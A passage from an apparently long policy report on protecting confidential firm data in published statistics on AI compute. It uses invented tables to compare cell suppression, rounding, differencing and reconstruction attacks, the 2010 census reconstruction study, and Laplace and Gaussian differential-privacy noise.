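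A national total of all rented AI compute would probably be safe for customers, since many companies contribute to it. Whether it is safe for providers depends on how much of the market the two largest hold. A total for training alone is less clearly safe. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and breaking that training down by region or type of chip would leave even fewer in each cell, so most of the table would probably be blank.

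Cells for the largest runs are the most likely to be withheld. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that two models, from different developers, were above 10^26 FLOP. An agency could not have published the total compute of such runs unless a third developer had also passed that size. The problem should ease at any fixed threshold as more developers cross it, but it will return at each higher threshold.

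Figures on concentration can disclose a firm's use because they measure the shares of the largest firms. If the agency published the total and Customer 1's share of 60%, anyone could calculate Customer 1's figure of 600. A combined share for the top three customers, 93%, is safer, but Customer 2 could still subtract its own 250 from the 930 and learn that Customer 1's figure is no more than 680, which is 13% above the true figure.

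### Publishing less detail

An agency can publish every cell with less precision instead of leaving some blank. In *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?*, Mark Mather of PRB, an American population research organization, explains that coarsening covers rounding, ranges and larger categories. The US Department of Commerce made coarsening its preferred method in June 2026. Agencies had mostly used it alongside other protections, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, an online tool for comparing methods.

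Merging categories is the most natural first step. The agency could combine the two top size bands and report 7 runs above 10^26 FLOP, if they came from at least three developers. But readers would lose the only figure that shows how far the largest developer has scaled its runs. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology recommends redesigning tables this way, particularly for new surveys, but says merging can't usually remove every unsafe cell.

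A range lets the agency publish a category without giving its exact figure. If the agency reported that training used between 750 and 1,250 million GPU-hours, Customer 2 could conclude only that Customer 1 used at most 1,000 million, compared with at most 750 million from the exact total. But growth would become very hard to measure. If the next figure fell in the range from 1,250 to 1,750 million, use might have grown by anywhere from almost nothing to 133%.

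Rounding loses less information. If the agency rounds to the nearest 100 million, readers know only that the total lies between 950 and 1,050 million. Customer 2's upper limit for Customer 1 rises to 800 million, an error of 33%, which is enough to satisfy a p of 30. The agency has to round the related figures too, or readers could recover the training figure by subtracting an exact figure for inference from an exact total. Rounding works less well for small counts. If the three size bands contain 40, 6 and 1 runs, rounding to the nearest 5 gives 40, 5 and 0, so the largest run disappears from the counts.

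A related method, controlled tabular adjustment, replaces an unsafe figure with a false one far enough from the true value to protect it, then changes other cells slightly so that the table still adds up. The agency could print 1,030 for training and 1,970 for inference and leave the total at 3,000. Customer 2's upper estimate for Customer 1 would then be 780, which is 30% too high. The training figure would be off by only 3%, much less than the error from most ranges, but the agency would knowingly publish wrong numbers and would have to tell readers so.

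Agencies can also delay publishing a figure until it is less sensitive, but AI figures go out of date quickly. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, a figure published two years late describes runs about one twenty-first the size of current ones. It could still help researchers study long-term trends, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

### Asking the dominant firm

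An agency can publish an exact figure if the firm whose data might be revealed agrees. In the committee's 2005 survey, the Census Bureau and the Energy Information Administration accepted such waivers, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the tax authority's statistics division did not.

One firm's consent may not be enough to publish the total. Suppose Customer 1 agreed and also announced its own 600 million GPU-hours. Everyone would know that the other five customers had used 400 million. Customer 3 could subtract its own 80 million and conclude that Customer 2 used at most 320 million, which is 28% above the true 250 million. Because that estimate is within 30% of the true figure, an agency using p = 30 would need Customer 2's permission too.

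AI developers that treat their training compute as a trade secret have little reason to agree to the publication of figures they dominate. Some might agree only when the figure was large enough to impress investors. The published series would then have gaps in the quarters when the largest developer wanted to hide its figure.

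## Recovering one firm's figures from published tables

An agency applies the p-percent rule to one cell at a time, and its software can check a single table for blanks that readers could fill by subtraction. But readers can combine tables from different reports and quarters, and add what they know from elsewhere, so two totals that are each safe to publish alone can together reveal one customer's exact use.

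### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose Customer 2, with 250 million GPU-hours, is the only foreign customer in the invented market. The agency's quarterly report gives 1,000 million GPU-hours for all customers. A separate report on domestic AI gives 750 million for customers based in the United States. Both totals have at least five contributors and pass the p-percent rule at p = 10, but the difference between them is Customer 2's exact figure:

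1,000 − 750 = 250

Statisticians call this attack differencing. It works whenever an agency publishes totals for two groups that differ by a single firm, which can happen by accident. Suppose the survey expanded to include the seventh developer, which used 500 million GPU-hours on its own cluster. To keep the series comparable with earlier quarters, the agency might publish the total both without that developer (1,000 million) and with it (1,500 million). Anyone could then subtract one total from the other to get the developer's figure.

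Differencing also works over time, as the earlier example of Customer 3's expansion showed. Suppose the total rises from 1,000 to 1,150 million GPU-hours because Customer 1 has added 150 million. Readers could rarely be sure that the other five customers' use had stayed the same. If each of those five might have grown or shrunk by up to 5%, an outsider could place Customer 1's growth between 130 and 170 million. Customer 2 knows its own change exactly, so it would be unsure only about the four smallest customers, which together use 150 million GPU-hours. It could place Customer 1's growth between 142.5 and 157.5 million, within 5% of the true figure.

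Customer 2 can estimate Customer 1's use only to within 25%, as the p-percent test showed. A competitor can therefore use published totals to learn how fast a firm is growing even when it cannot closely estimate how much the firm uses, and the growth may matter more to it. The attack is weaker when the whole market is growing. If the other five customers had grown by between 0 and 30%, Customer 1's growth could have been between 30 and 150 million.

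### Solving several totals together

Each published total is an equation whose unknowns are the contributors' figures. A reader with enough independent equations can solve for the unknowns, which is called a reconstruction attack. Solving for six customers' figures takes six independent equations, but fewer can be enough to expose one customer's figure.

Suppose the agency publishes these three totals, and that competitors know which customers belong to each group:

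| Published total (invented) | Customers included | GPU-hours, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1,000 |
| Customers training language models | 1, 2, 3 | 930 |
| Customers using the newest chips | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 320 |

Each total has at least three contributors and passes at p = 10. The second and third totals add up to 1,250 million, which counts Customer 2 twice and every other customer once. Subtracting the 1,000 million total for all customers leaves Customer 2's 250 million.

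The reader can also calculate that Customers 1 and 3 together used 930 − 250 = 680 million. Customer 3 can subtract its own 80 million and learn that Customer 1 used exactly 600 million. Customers 4, 5 and 6 together used the remaining 70 million, so none of them used more than that.

A careful agency could catch this example before publication by using software to test whether a set of equations determines any one figure. But the test has to include every related table, even those from other agencies, and it can't include everything readers know.

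Rounding helps if it is coarse enough. If the agency rounds all three totals to the nearest 10 million, each may be off by up to 5 million, so a reader still knows that Customer 2's figure is between 235 and 265 million. If it rounds to the nearest 100 million, the totals become 1,000, 900 and 300, and Customer 2's figure could be anywhere between 50 and 350 million. Other tables that include Customer 2 could narrow the range again. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Census Bureau, says in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that suppression and coarsening can often be undone.

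### How much error prevents reconstruction

In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how inaccurate published answers must be to stop such an attack. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result for a database of n people, each with one secret yes-or-no answer. The attacker knows everything else about them and sees approximate counts of the "yes" answers in various groups.

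In the simplest version, the attacker sees a count for every possible group, and each count is within E of the truth. The attacker then guesses everyone's secret, choosing any set of guesses that fits every count to within E. At most 4E of those guesses can be wrong, so if the counts are off by up to 5% of the population, the attacker still gets at least 80% of the secrets right.

The attacker would reject any guess that is wrong about more than 4E people. Such a guess must contain more than 2E false "yes" answers or more than 2E false "no" answers. For the group of people with the more common error, the guessed count therefore differs from the true count by more than 2E. The published count for that group is within E of the true count, so it is more than E away from the guessed count, and the attacker rejects the guess.

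This version requires 2ⁿ counts, which is far too many for a large population, but six customers form only 64 possible groups. Cohen and colleagues note that the argument also works for numerical secrets, such as GPU-hours. If an agency published all 64 totals with errors of up to 10 million GPU-hours each, the attacker's errors for the six customers would add up to no more than 40 million. This is a limit on what is possible rather than a forecast, because no agency would publish all 64 totals when some of them cover a single customer.

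Dinur and Nissim's more practical attack needs a number of random groups that is only proportional to n. The attacker solves for the secrets with linear programming and gets at most about E² of them wrong, up to a constant factor. To protect most people, E must therefore be at least on the order of √n:

| Number of people or firms (n) | √n | √n as a share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
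| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 41% |

The constant is unspecified, so these figures show only how the required error changes with n. Errors of this size are tolerable in a national census's large counts, but in a table of six firms they would be nearly half the largest possible count. The attack still works efficiently if only three-quarters of the answers are accurate.

But the theorem doesn't cover every table. Cohen and colleagues say agencies can protect histograms and counts above thresholds with much smaller errors. The invented table of training runs by size is a histogram, so an agency that published only this table would not need errors of order √n. It would need errors that large if it also published counts for many overlapping groups, such as runs by region, chip type and owner.

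Preventing reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that everyone is protected. If an agency deleted a random half of the records and scaled up its counts, no attacker could recover the deleted half, but the tables might still reveal everything about the people whose records remained.

### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested reconstruction on its own 2010 tables. It had protected them mainly by swapping the records of some households between locations. It then published detailed counts for census blocks, some of which have only one resident.

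*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) begins with a census block in Yankton, South Dakota, that has one resident. One table shows that the resident is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Combining the tables gives a record that no single table contains. For a block in Alabama with 16 residents, only one set of 16 records is consistent with the tables.

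For the whole country, the team used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. They wrote each count as an equation and had software search for records that fitted all of them. This produced a list of 309 million people with their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When the team compared the list with the confidential responses as they were before swapping, 46.6% of the records matched on all five. When they grouped ages into 38 bands instead of using exact years, 91.9% matched.

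A reconstruction is less convincing if many others fit the same tables. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that there were "a practically infinite number" of them. Abowd and colleagues, who had been looking into the same concern since early 2019, calculated how much any two solutions could differ, still using age bands. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible. Nationally, at most 20.1% of records could differ between solutions. An attacker could make the same calculation from public data and learn which blocks had only one solution, though that solution would show the records as they stood after swapping.

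The team then attached names to the reconstructed records by matching them to commercial data by block, sex and age, and checked the inferred race and ethnicity against the real census responses. Of 166 million attempted identifications, 68 million were correct. When the team instead used accurate names, addresses and ages from the census itself, 209 million of 268 million were correct.

### The dispute over chance

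In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with random guessing. They worked from an earlier version of the experiment, in which 46.48% of reconstructed records matched someone on the same block.

Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks filled with people of random age and sex. A random combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Guessing that everyone belonged to the block's largest racial and ethnic group would be right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result. They also pointed out that large blocks had three times the match rate of small ones, as expected if chance produced most matches.

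This explanation fits small blocks less well. In blocks with fewer than ten people, just over 20% of the Bureau's records matched, but random guesses of age and sex alone were right only 2.6% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper replied that the tables give ages in five-year groups, so guessing the exact year within the correct group would succeed about one time in five. That may well explain the 20%, but it also means the tables had already revealed the person's age group.

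Abowd and colleagues criticized the simulation for letting several guesses match the same real person, whereas their method used each record only once. They also added the missing comparison, with one guesser that always picks the block's most common race and ethnicity and another that picks each group in proportion to its share of the block's population. The table shows how often each method was right when it attempted an identification. An "unusual resident" is someone who differs from the block's largest group, is the only person there of their sex and age band, and lives in a block with only one possible reconstruction.

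| People and attacker's data | Reconstruction | Most common group | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Unusual residents, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Unusual residents, accurate data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, reconstruction was barely better than guessing, and with commercial data it was worse than picking the most common group. Ruggles and Van Riper were therefore right that the overall match rate is a poor measure of disclosure. But in a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, picking the most common group is always wrong for the Asian resident. Abowd and colleagues count an inference about a person as a breach only if it depends on that person's own response, and their results for unusual residents are strong evidence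 of such breaches.

The group is fairly small, at 3.4 million people, or about 1% of the population. Even with accurate data, the attack attempted to identify only 2.4 million of them. With commercial data, it attempted 587,000 and identified 560,000 correctly.

Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that outsiders would bother with such an attack, since most census answers are not very sensitive. The experiment shows what an attacker could do, but *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's responses.

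### What outsiders know about compute users

The census attackers needed a commercial database to match names to records, but a competitor reading compute tables would usually know the names already and might have good estimates of several figures. The following table applies the same reasoning to compute and is not based on any test on real compute statistics.

| Outside knowledge | What it adds | Published tables it can break |
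|---|---|---|
| A contributor's own figure | An exact amount to subtract | Totals with few contributors; counts of the largest runs |
| Earnings filings | Approximate sales of one provider | Totals across providers |
| Contract announcements | Who rents from whom, and from when | Quarterly totals; totals by type of customer |
| Power permits | The most chips a site can run | Regional totals |
| Satellite images | When a site opened or expanded | Regional totals over time |

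A contributor can use its own figure to learn about competitors, even from a table of counts. If the agency reports one run above 10^27 FLOP, the developer that did it learns that no competitor in the survey has exceeded that threshold.

Filings are less precise, but they can remove most of the uncertainty about a rival's figure. Suppose Provider B reports $540 million in revenue from training, and customers pay between $1.80 and $2.20 per GPU-hour. Provider B therefore sold between 245 and 300 million GPU-hours. Provider C can subtract this range and its own 90 million from the total of 1,000 million to estimate that Provider A sold between 610 and 665 million. The true figure is 640 million. Without the filing, Provider C would know only that Provider A sold no more than 910 million. Real filings would probably give a wider range, because they often combine training with inference and other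 services.

Contract announcements help readers work out which firms belong to a group. Recovering Customer 2's figure from the three overlapping totals depended on knowing that it was the only customer that both trained language models and used the newest chips. An announcement can also show when a customer's use should rise, which makes differencing between quarters easier. For example, a reader could use CoreWeave's disclosure of large commitments from OpenAI and Meta.

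Power permits matter most for regional tables. In the invented regional table, the South used 800 million GPU-hours for training and inference. Suppose its three data centers used 400, 250 and 150 million. The total passes the p-percent rule even at p = 30. But permits show that the two smaller sites can draw at most 178 and 110 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, those two sites together can deliver at most about 420 million GPU-hours in a quarter. If a reader also assumes that they run at 80% of capacity or more, they delivered at least 336 million. The largest site then used between 380 and 464 million GPU-hours. With only the regional total, the reader would know just that it used no more than 800 million.

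Satellite images could show which site had grown since the last quarter. If only the largest site had added a building, readers could reasonably attribute most of a rise in the South's total to it. But a new building may stand empty for months, so the images are more useful for ruling sites out than for measuring their use.

### Tables of people and tables of firms

Dinur and Nissim proved that reconstruction works when published answers are accurate, numerous and sufficiently varied. The census experiment showed that real tables can meet these conditions. *Anonymization*, a review of research on protecting data, describes it as the only known documented success against real, predefined statistics. The experiment's findings don't transfer directly to compute. The Bureau's team had about 5 billion independent counts for 309 million people, or about 16 per person, while a short compute report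 might contain only a few totals per firm. Counts of people must also be whole numbers, which rules out many solutions, whereas GPU-hours can take almost any value. A compute report with few tables would probably not allow a complete reconstruction.

But a competitor rarely needs a reconstruction attack. *Anonymization* points out that attacks based on Dinur and Nissim's work usually assume an attacker who knows everything about each person except one secret, and therefore knows who is counted in each total. That assumption is much more plausible for a handful of AI developers whose suppliers and projects are in the news than for a city's residents. With so few contributors, simple subtraction can be enough. Subtraction takes almost no effort and may reveal a trade secret, so doubts about whether anyone would bother are less reassuring here than for the census.

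An agency would still need to test each release against what competitors could already estimate without it. If permits already let competitors estimate a developer's use to within 10%, a published total that gives an estimate to within 25% adds little. If outsiders have only rough estimates from test scores, they would learn a great deal from the same total.

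## Adding noise to counts of training runs

An agency can check a table against the attacks it thinks of, but it can't list everything competitors know. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much a published figure can add to anyone's knowledge, whatever they knew before. The agency adds a random number to each count and publishes the result.

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) shows how much noise a statistic needs. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), turns the theory into advice for practitioners. According to NIST, the wording of the final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is more precise. The formulas in these works apply to any count, including those in the invented table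 of 47 training runs, though none of the works deals with AI compute.

### The definition

Imagine two versions of the agency's data. One includes a certain developer's run above 10^27 FLOP, and the other is identical except that this run is missing. Two data sets that differ in one privacy unit, here one run, are neighbors. Let M be the agency's whole procedure, from counting the runs to adding the noise. M satisfies differential privacy if, for all neighboring data sets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible results,

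Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Either data set can be D₁, so the limit applies in both directions. If δ is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the run as without it.

At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. A competitor that thinks there is a 50% chance that the run took place can be at most 73% sure after reading the table. A competitor that started at 10% can reach at most 23%. These limits hold even for a competitor that knows about every other run in the country. At ε = 0.1, the table could raise the first competitor's estimate only from 50% to about 52%, but at ε = 5 it could raise it to more than 99%.

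Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and that the protection higher values give depends on the situation.

The other parameter, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails. It has to be very small because a procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full can satisfy the definition if δ is greater than 1/n. With 47 runs, a δ of 0.03 would let the agency publish every detail of one run. Near and Darais consider 10^−5 reasonable in most cases.

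### Noise that hides one run

The noise has to be large enough to mask the largest change that one privacy unit can make to the result, called the sensitivity. Each run falls into one size band, so the sensitivity of the run counts is 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds a random number y to each count. The probability density of y is proportional to

e^(−ε|y| ÷ Δ)

where Δ is the sensitivity. Positive and negative numbers are equally likely, and small ones are more likely than large ones.

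To see why this satisfies the definition, suppose ε is 1 and the agency publishes 1.8 for the top band. The noise was 0.8 if the true count is 1, and 1.8 if it is 0. The probability densities of those noise values are proportional to e^(−0.8) and e^(−1.8), so the published figure is e times as likely if the run exists. A published figure of 0.4 would be slightly more likely if the run didn't exist. No figure can shift the odds by more than a factor of e, because the noise needed under the two true counts never differs in size by more than 1.

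The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × Δ/ε, or about 1.4 for the run counts. (Dwork and colleagues leave out the √2.) The next table shows how the noise affects each band.

| Size of run, in FLOP | True count (invented) | Standard deviation as a share of the count | Range of 95% of published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 40 | 3.5% | 37 to 43 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 6 | 24% | 3 to 9 |
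| Above 10^27 | 1 | 141% | −2 to 4 |

The noise is on the same scale in every band, so it distorts small counts the most. It can also make a rise between two quarters look like a fall. If the lowest band grew from 40 to 50 runs, the published figures would almost certainly show a rise. They would wrongly show a fall about 6% of the time if the middle band grew from 6 to 9, and 28% of the time if the top band grew from 1 to 2.

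Raising ε to 10 would cut the standard deviation of the top count to 0.14, and rounding to the nearest whole number would give the right answer 99% of the time. But a competitor that knew nobody else had done such a run would then be almost certain that this developer had, because an accurate count of a cell with a single run reveals that run. Enough noise to prevent this would also prevent an agency from using the table to find out whether a particular run took place. ICO's *Differential privacy*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, recommends the method for broad trends rather than for detecting anomalies.

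The agency also has to fix the size bands in advance and publish a figure for every band, including the empty ones. If it added a band above 10^28 FLOP only when the first such run appeared, the new row would reveal the run, no matter how much noise was in the count.

The amount of noise depends on how neighboring data sets are defined. Dwork and colleagues define them by replacing one record with another instead of adding or removing one. A run that moves from one band to another changes two counts by 1 each, so the sensitivity is 2 and the standard deviation doubles to 2.8. An agency that doubled the noise would protect a run's size as strongly as its existence. With the smaller noise, the published table can change a competitor's odds about which band a known run belongs to by a factor of up to e², or 7.4.

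### Gaussian noise for many tables

The Gaussian mechanism draws noise from the normal distribution, or bell curve. For ε below 1, Near and Darais give its standard deviation as

σ = Δ₂ × √(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

Here Δ₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes that one unit can cause, while the Laplace mechanism uses the sum of their absolute values. With δ at 10^−5 and ε just under 1, the Gaussian noise added to one count has a standard deviation of almost 5, more than three times that of Laplace noise.

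Gaussian noise is smaller than Laplace noise only when one run appears in many counts. If the agency published k separate tables of runs, by size, region, chip type and so on, one run would change k counts by 1 each. Laplace noise scales with the sum of these changes, which is k, while Gaussian noise scales with the square root of the sum of their squares, which is √k. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.4k with Laplace noise and 4.8√k with Gaussian noise, so Gaussian noise is smaller once there are twelve or more tables. At twelve tables, either kind has a standard deviation of about 17 runs, which would obscure the count in the middle band. A short report on compute should use Laplace noise and as few tables as possible.

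### Protecting a run, a customer or a provider

So far the privacy unit has been one run. Near and Darais argue that the choice of unit is in many ways more important than ε. In their example, a coffee stand sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. Noise that hides one sale doesn't hide whether this customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200.

A compute provider is in the same position as that customer. Suppose the six invented customers did 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 and 2 of the 47 runs, and Provider A hosted 20 runs, Provider B 15 and Provider C 12. If Providers B and C pooled their figures, they could subtract their 27 runs from the sum of the three published bands. That sum has a standard deviation of 2.4, so they could estimate Provider A's total fairly closely. To hide that total, the agency would have to treat all of a provider's runs as one unit and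 raise the sensitivity to 20.

| Privacy unit (ε = 1) | Most runs in one unit | Standard deviation | As a share of the 40 runs in the lowest band | What the noise leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 1.4 | 3.5% | Roughly how many runs a customer or provider did |
| One customer | 10 | 14 | 35% | Roughly how many runs a provider with many customers hosted |
| One provider | 20 | 28 | 71% | What outsiders can infer without that provider's data |

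With the provider as the unit, 95% of the published figures for the lowest band would fall between −20 and 100, so the count would be useless even for rough planning. With the customer as the unit, the range would be 10 to 70. That is still imprecise, but it would usually be enough to distinguish between Epoch AI's lowest and highest scenarios for the start of 2027, which are 10 and 80 models.

The agency can reduce the noise by capping how many runs it counts from each provider. With a cap of 12, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 28 to 17, but the agency has to drop 8 of Provider A's runs and 3 of Provider B's, which makes the total 11 too low before it adds noise. The typical error from both sources is about 20 runs out of 47, and no other cap gives a smaller error in this market. The agency wouldn't know which cap is best, because it has to choose one without looking at the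 data. A cap based on the data could reveal something about the largest provider.

The difficulty is that a few providers host most of the runs. At ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of 5% of the total or less only if no provider hosted more than about 3.5% of the runs. That would require at least 29 providers, but Seferis and Fist assume there are fewer than ten. The agency could instead raise ε to 12, but a published figure could then change the odds a competitor assigns to a guess about a provider by a factor of about 160,000.

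The run is therefore the only one of the three units that gives fairly accurate counts at ε = 1. It protects a developer that wants to keep one large run secret, but it doesn't hide how much training business a provider has, and the agency would have to tell providers so. Some might accept this, since investors already get figures on their revenue and largest customers. If a developer splits a run among three providers and nobody links the pieces, the table counts it as three runs, and the guarantee for the whole run weakens from ε = 1 to ε = 3.

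Leaving the unit unstated can mislead people about what is protected. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy blogger Ted, describes data on city travel that Google shared with researchers at an ε of 0.66. The guarantee covered whether a person made a trip between two particular areas in one week. The resulting paper didn't say this explicitly, so readers could think the guarantee covered everything a person did. Other researchers pointed this out, and the authors published a clarification.

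Whichever unit the noise protects, readers can still make inferences about it that don't depend on its own data. If the table showed that runs above 10^26 FLOP had become common, readers might guess that a particular well-funded developer had done one, and they could make the same guess if the table left out that developer's runs. The noise also doesn't protect exact figures that the agency or a provider publishes elsewhere.

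### Who adds the noise

If providers trust the agency with exact counts, the agency can add the noise once, with a standard deviation of 1.4 in each band. This is the central model. In the local model, each contributor adds noise before sending its data. When three providers do this separately, the variances add up, and the standard deviation of each total is

√3 × 1.4 = 2.4

The lowest band would still be accurate to about 6%, but the error in the middle band would rise from 24% to 41%. With ten providers, the standard deviation would be 4.5.

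This adds much less noise to the total than the usual local model, in which every person adds noise to their own record. The ICO notes that such systems need many more users to give useful results. Here each provider counts its own runs exactly before adding noise, so the total contains three random numbers instead of 47.

Noise scaled to one run hides only individual runs from the agency. Officials would still see that Provider A had hosted about 20 runs. To hide all of a provider's runs, each provider would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 28. The noise in the total would then have a standard deviation of 49, which is more than the number of runs in the market.

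Noise that providers add themselves is also harder to audit. If Provider A hosted 16 runs in the lowest band but reported 14, an official who hadn't seen the exact count couldn't easily tell whether the report was false or the difference was due to random noise. Cryptographic methods can compute the total and add noise only once, without anyone seeing the exact inputs. Near and Darais warn that such methods are usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, though this would hardly matter for adding three numbers.

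### Error ranges and negative counts

An agency that withholds cells has to keep parts of its rule secret, but one that adds noise can publish its method in full. The size of the noise depends only on ε and the sensitivity, so printing it reveals nothing about any run. For Laplace noise, 95% of published figures are within

ln(20) × Δ/ε

of the true count. With the run as the unit and ε = 1, this is 3.0 runs in either direction. If the agency published −0.6 for the top band, readers could work out a range from −3.6 to 2.4 and conclude that there were probably no more than two such runs.

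The range should come with a warning that it covers only the noise. Errors in the underlying data can easily be larger. For example, overestimating every run's compute by 18% would add about 7 runs to the total of 47.

Many readers will find a count of −0.6 absurd, and Near and Darais note that such figures can make people distrust the data. The agency can repair these figures without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't look at the exact counts again. This is called the post-processing property. However the agency changes the noisy figures, each final table corresponds to some set of noisy results, and the definition of differential privacy already limits how far the odds of every such set can shift.

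Rounding to whole numbers does little harm because the true count is a whole number and the noise is symmetric, so the rounded figures are still right on average. Replacing negative figures with zero is worse because it reduces only the errors that make counts too low. For an empty band, half the noisy counts are negative, and replacing them with zero raises the average published figure from 0 to 0.5. If a detailed table had 20 empty cells, their sum would be 10 runs too high on average. With the provider as the privacy unit, the published figure for the top band would average 10.5 runs instead of 1.

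The best solution is probably to publish both versions, with repaired figures in the main table and the original noisy ones in a file for analysts. Ted notes that the US Census Bureau did this for some of its 2020 data. Publishing the noisy figures caused no extra privacy loss, because the Bureau had produced the repaired figures from them.

### Wider bands and longer periods

Since the noise doesn't grow with the count, the agency can reduce the relative error by putting more runs in each cell. If it merges the top two bands before adding noise, it gets a count of 7 with a standard deviation of 1.4, an error of 20%. If it instead adds noise to each band and then sums the results, the standard deviation is 2.0 and the error is 29%. Before drawing the noise, the agency therefore has to decide how much detail it needs. Merging loses little useful detail here, because noise had already made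 the top row nearly worthless.

Publishing once a year instead of every quarter would also reduce the relative error, because the counts would be larger but the noise would not. Suppose all four quarters had the same numbers of runs, and the agency counted each run only in the period when it ended. The annual counts would be 160, 24 and 4 runs, and the noise would still have a standard deviation of 1.4. The error would be about 1% in the lowest band, 6% in the middle one and 35% in the top one. If the agency published quarterly tables as well, each run would appear twice, and the agency would have to add more noise or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

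A longer period doesn't reduce the relative error if the provider is the privacy unit. A provider that hosts 20 runs a quarter hosts 80 a year, so the sensitivity grows fourfold along with the count. The standard deviation of the noise rises to 113, which is 71% of the 160 runs in the lowest band, the same percentage as in the quarterly table.

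## Adding noise to GPU-hours when a few customers dominate

At ε = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 hides one training run in a count. A total of GPU-hours needs far more noise. To hide Customer 1 in the invented total of 1,000 million, the agency must scale the noise to that customer's entire use, 600 million. The standard deviation is √2 × 600 million, or about 849 million, and 95% of the published totals fall between about −800 million and 2,800 million.

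Using the training run as the privacy unit gave usable counts, but it helps much less with GPU-hours. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 350 million GPU-hours on the invented chip, so hiding it would still require noise with a standard deviation of about 490 million GPU-hours.

### How uneven compute use is

The invented market is deliberately lopsided, but real computing use can be even more so. Google's Borg system assigns jobs to the machines in its data centers. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) found in *Borg* that the top 1% of jobs consumed over 99% of the resources. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large items make up most of the sum.

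Tirmazi and colleagues based the Borg figure on records from eight clusters for May 2019, before the boom in large language models, and those clusters ran Google's general computing. The figure also describes use per job, while an agency would usually want to protect customers. One customer can run thousands of small jobs and a few huge ones, so use per customer is probably less uneven than use per job.

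The sizes of the invented training runs are similarly skewed. If every run were at the bottom of its size band, the largest of the 47 runs would account for half of all the operations. The number of runs above a given size falls as a power of that size, with an exponent of −0.83. An exponent closer to zero means a heavier tail. In *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023) simulated records with exponents of −1.2 and −1.5 to test privacy methods on skewed data, so the invented runs have a heavier tail than either set of records.

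### Clipping the largest customers

The usual way to reduce the noise is clipping, which works like the cap on runs per provider. The agency cuts every contribution above a limit down to the limit and scales the noise to that limit. The table shows how clipping changes the total and the noise at ε = 1, in millions of GPU-hours.

| Limit per customer | Total after clipping | Standard deviation of the noise | Typical error from both |
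|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,000 | 849 | 849 |
| 250 | 650 | 354 | 497 |
| 80 | 310 | 113 | 699 |
| 40 | 190 | 57 | 812 |

With a limit of 40, the published figure is fairly precise but falls near 190 million, when the true total is 1,000 million. A limit of 250 gives the smallest typical error, and even that error is half the true total. As with the cap on runs, the agency would have to choose the limit without looking at the data. A limit that would still cover the largest customer after a year of growth would have to be well above 600.

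Clipping also hides growth among the largest customers. If Customer 1 doubled its use to 1,200 million GPU-hours, the total with each customer clipped at 250 million would still be 650 million. An agency that wanted early warning of a very large project would miss it.

Without clipping, the agency could reduce the noise to 5% of the total by raising ε to 17. But a published figure could then change a competitor's odds that Customer 1 was in the data by a factor of up to 24 million.

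Seeman and colleagues had the same difficulty with far more contributors. They calculated that the error for sums of 1,000 heavy-tailed records was "prohibitively large" even at the best limit. They also tried clipping on a synthetic version of County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau's statistics on jobs and payrolls by county and industry. They capped each workplace at 1,000, 300 or 100 employees, with matching caps on payroll, but none of these limits came close to reasonable accuracy for jobs or payroll.

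### Multiplying each firm's figure by a secret factor

Agencies had a simpler way to add noise to business data well before differential privacy. *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data* (Evans, Zayatz and Slanta, 1998) proposed changing each firm's figure by a secret percentage before adding the figures up. US agencies later used the method for business tables, but the Commerce Department banned noise in its published statistics in June 2026.

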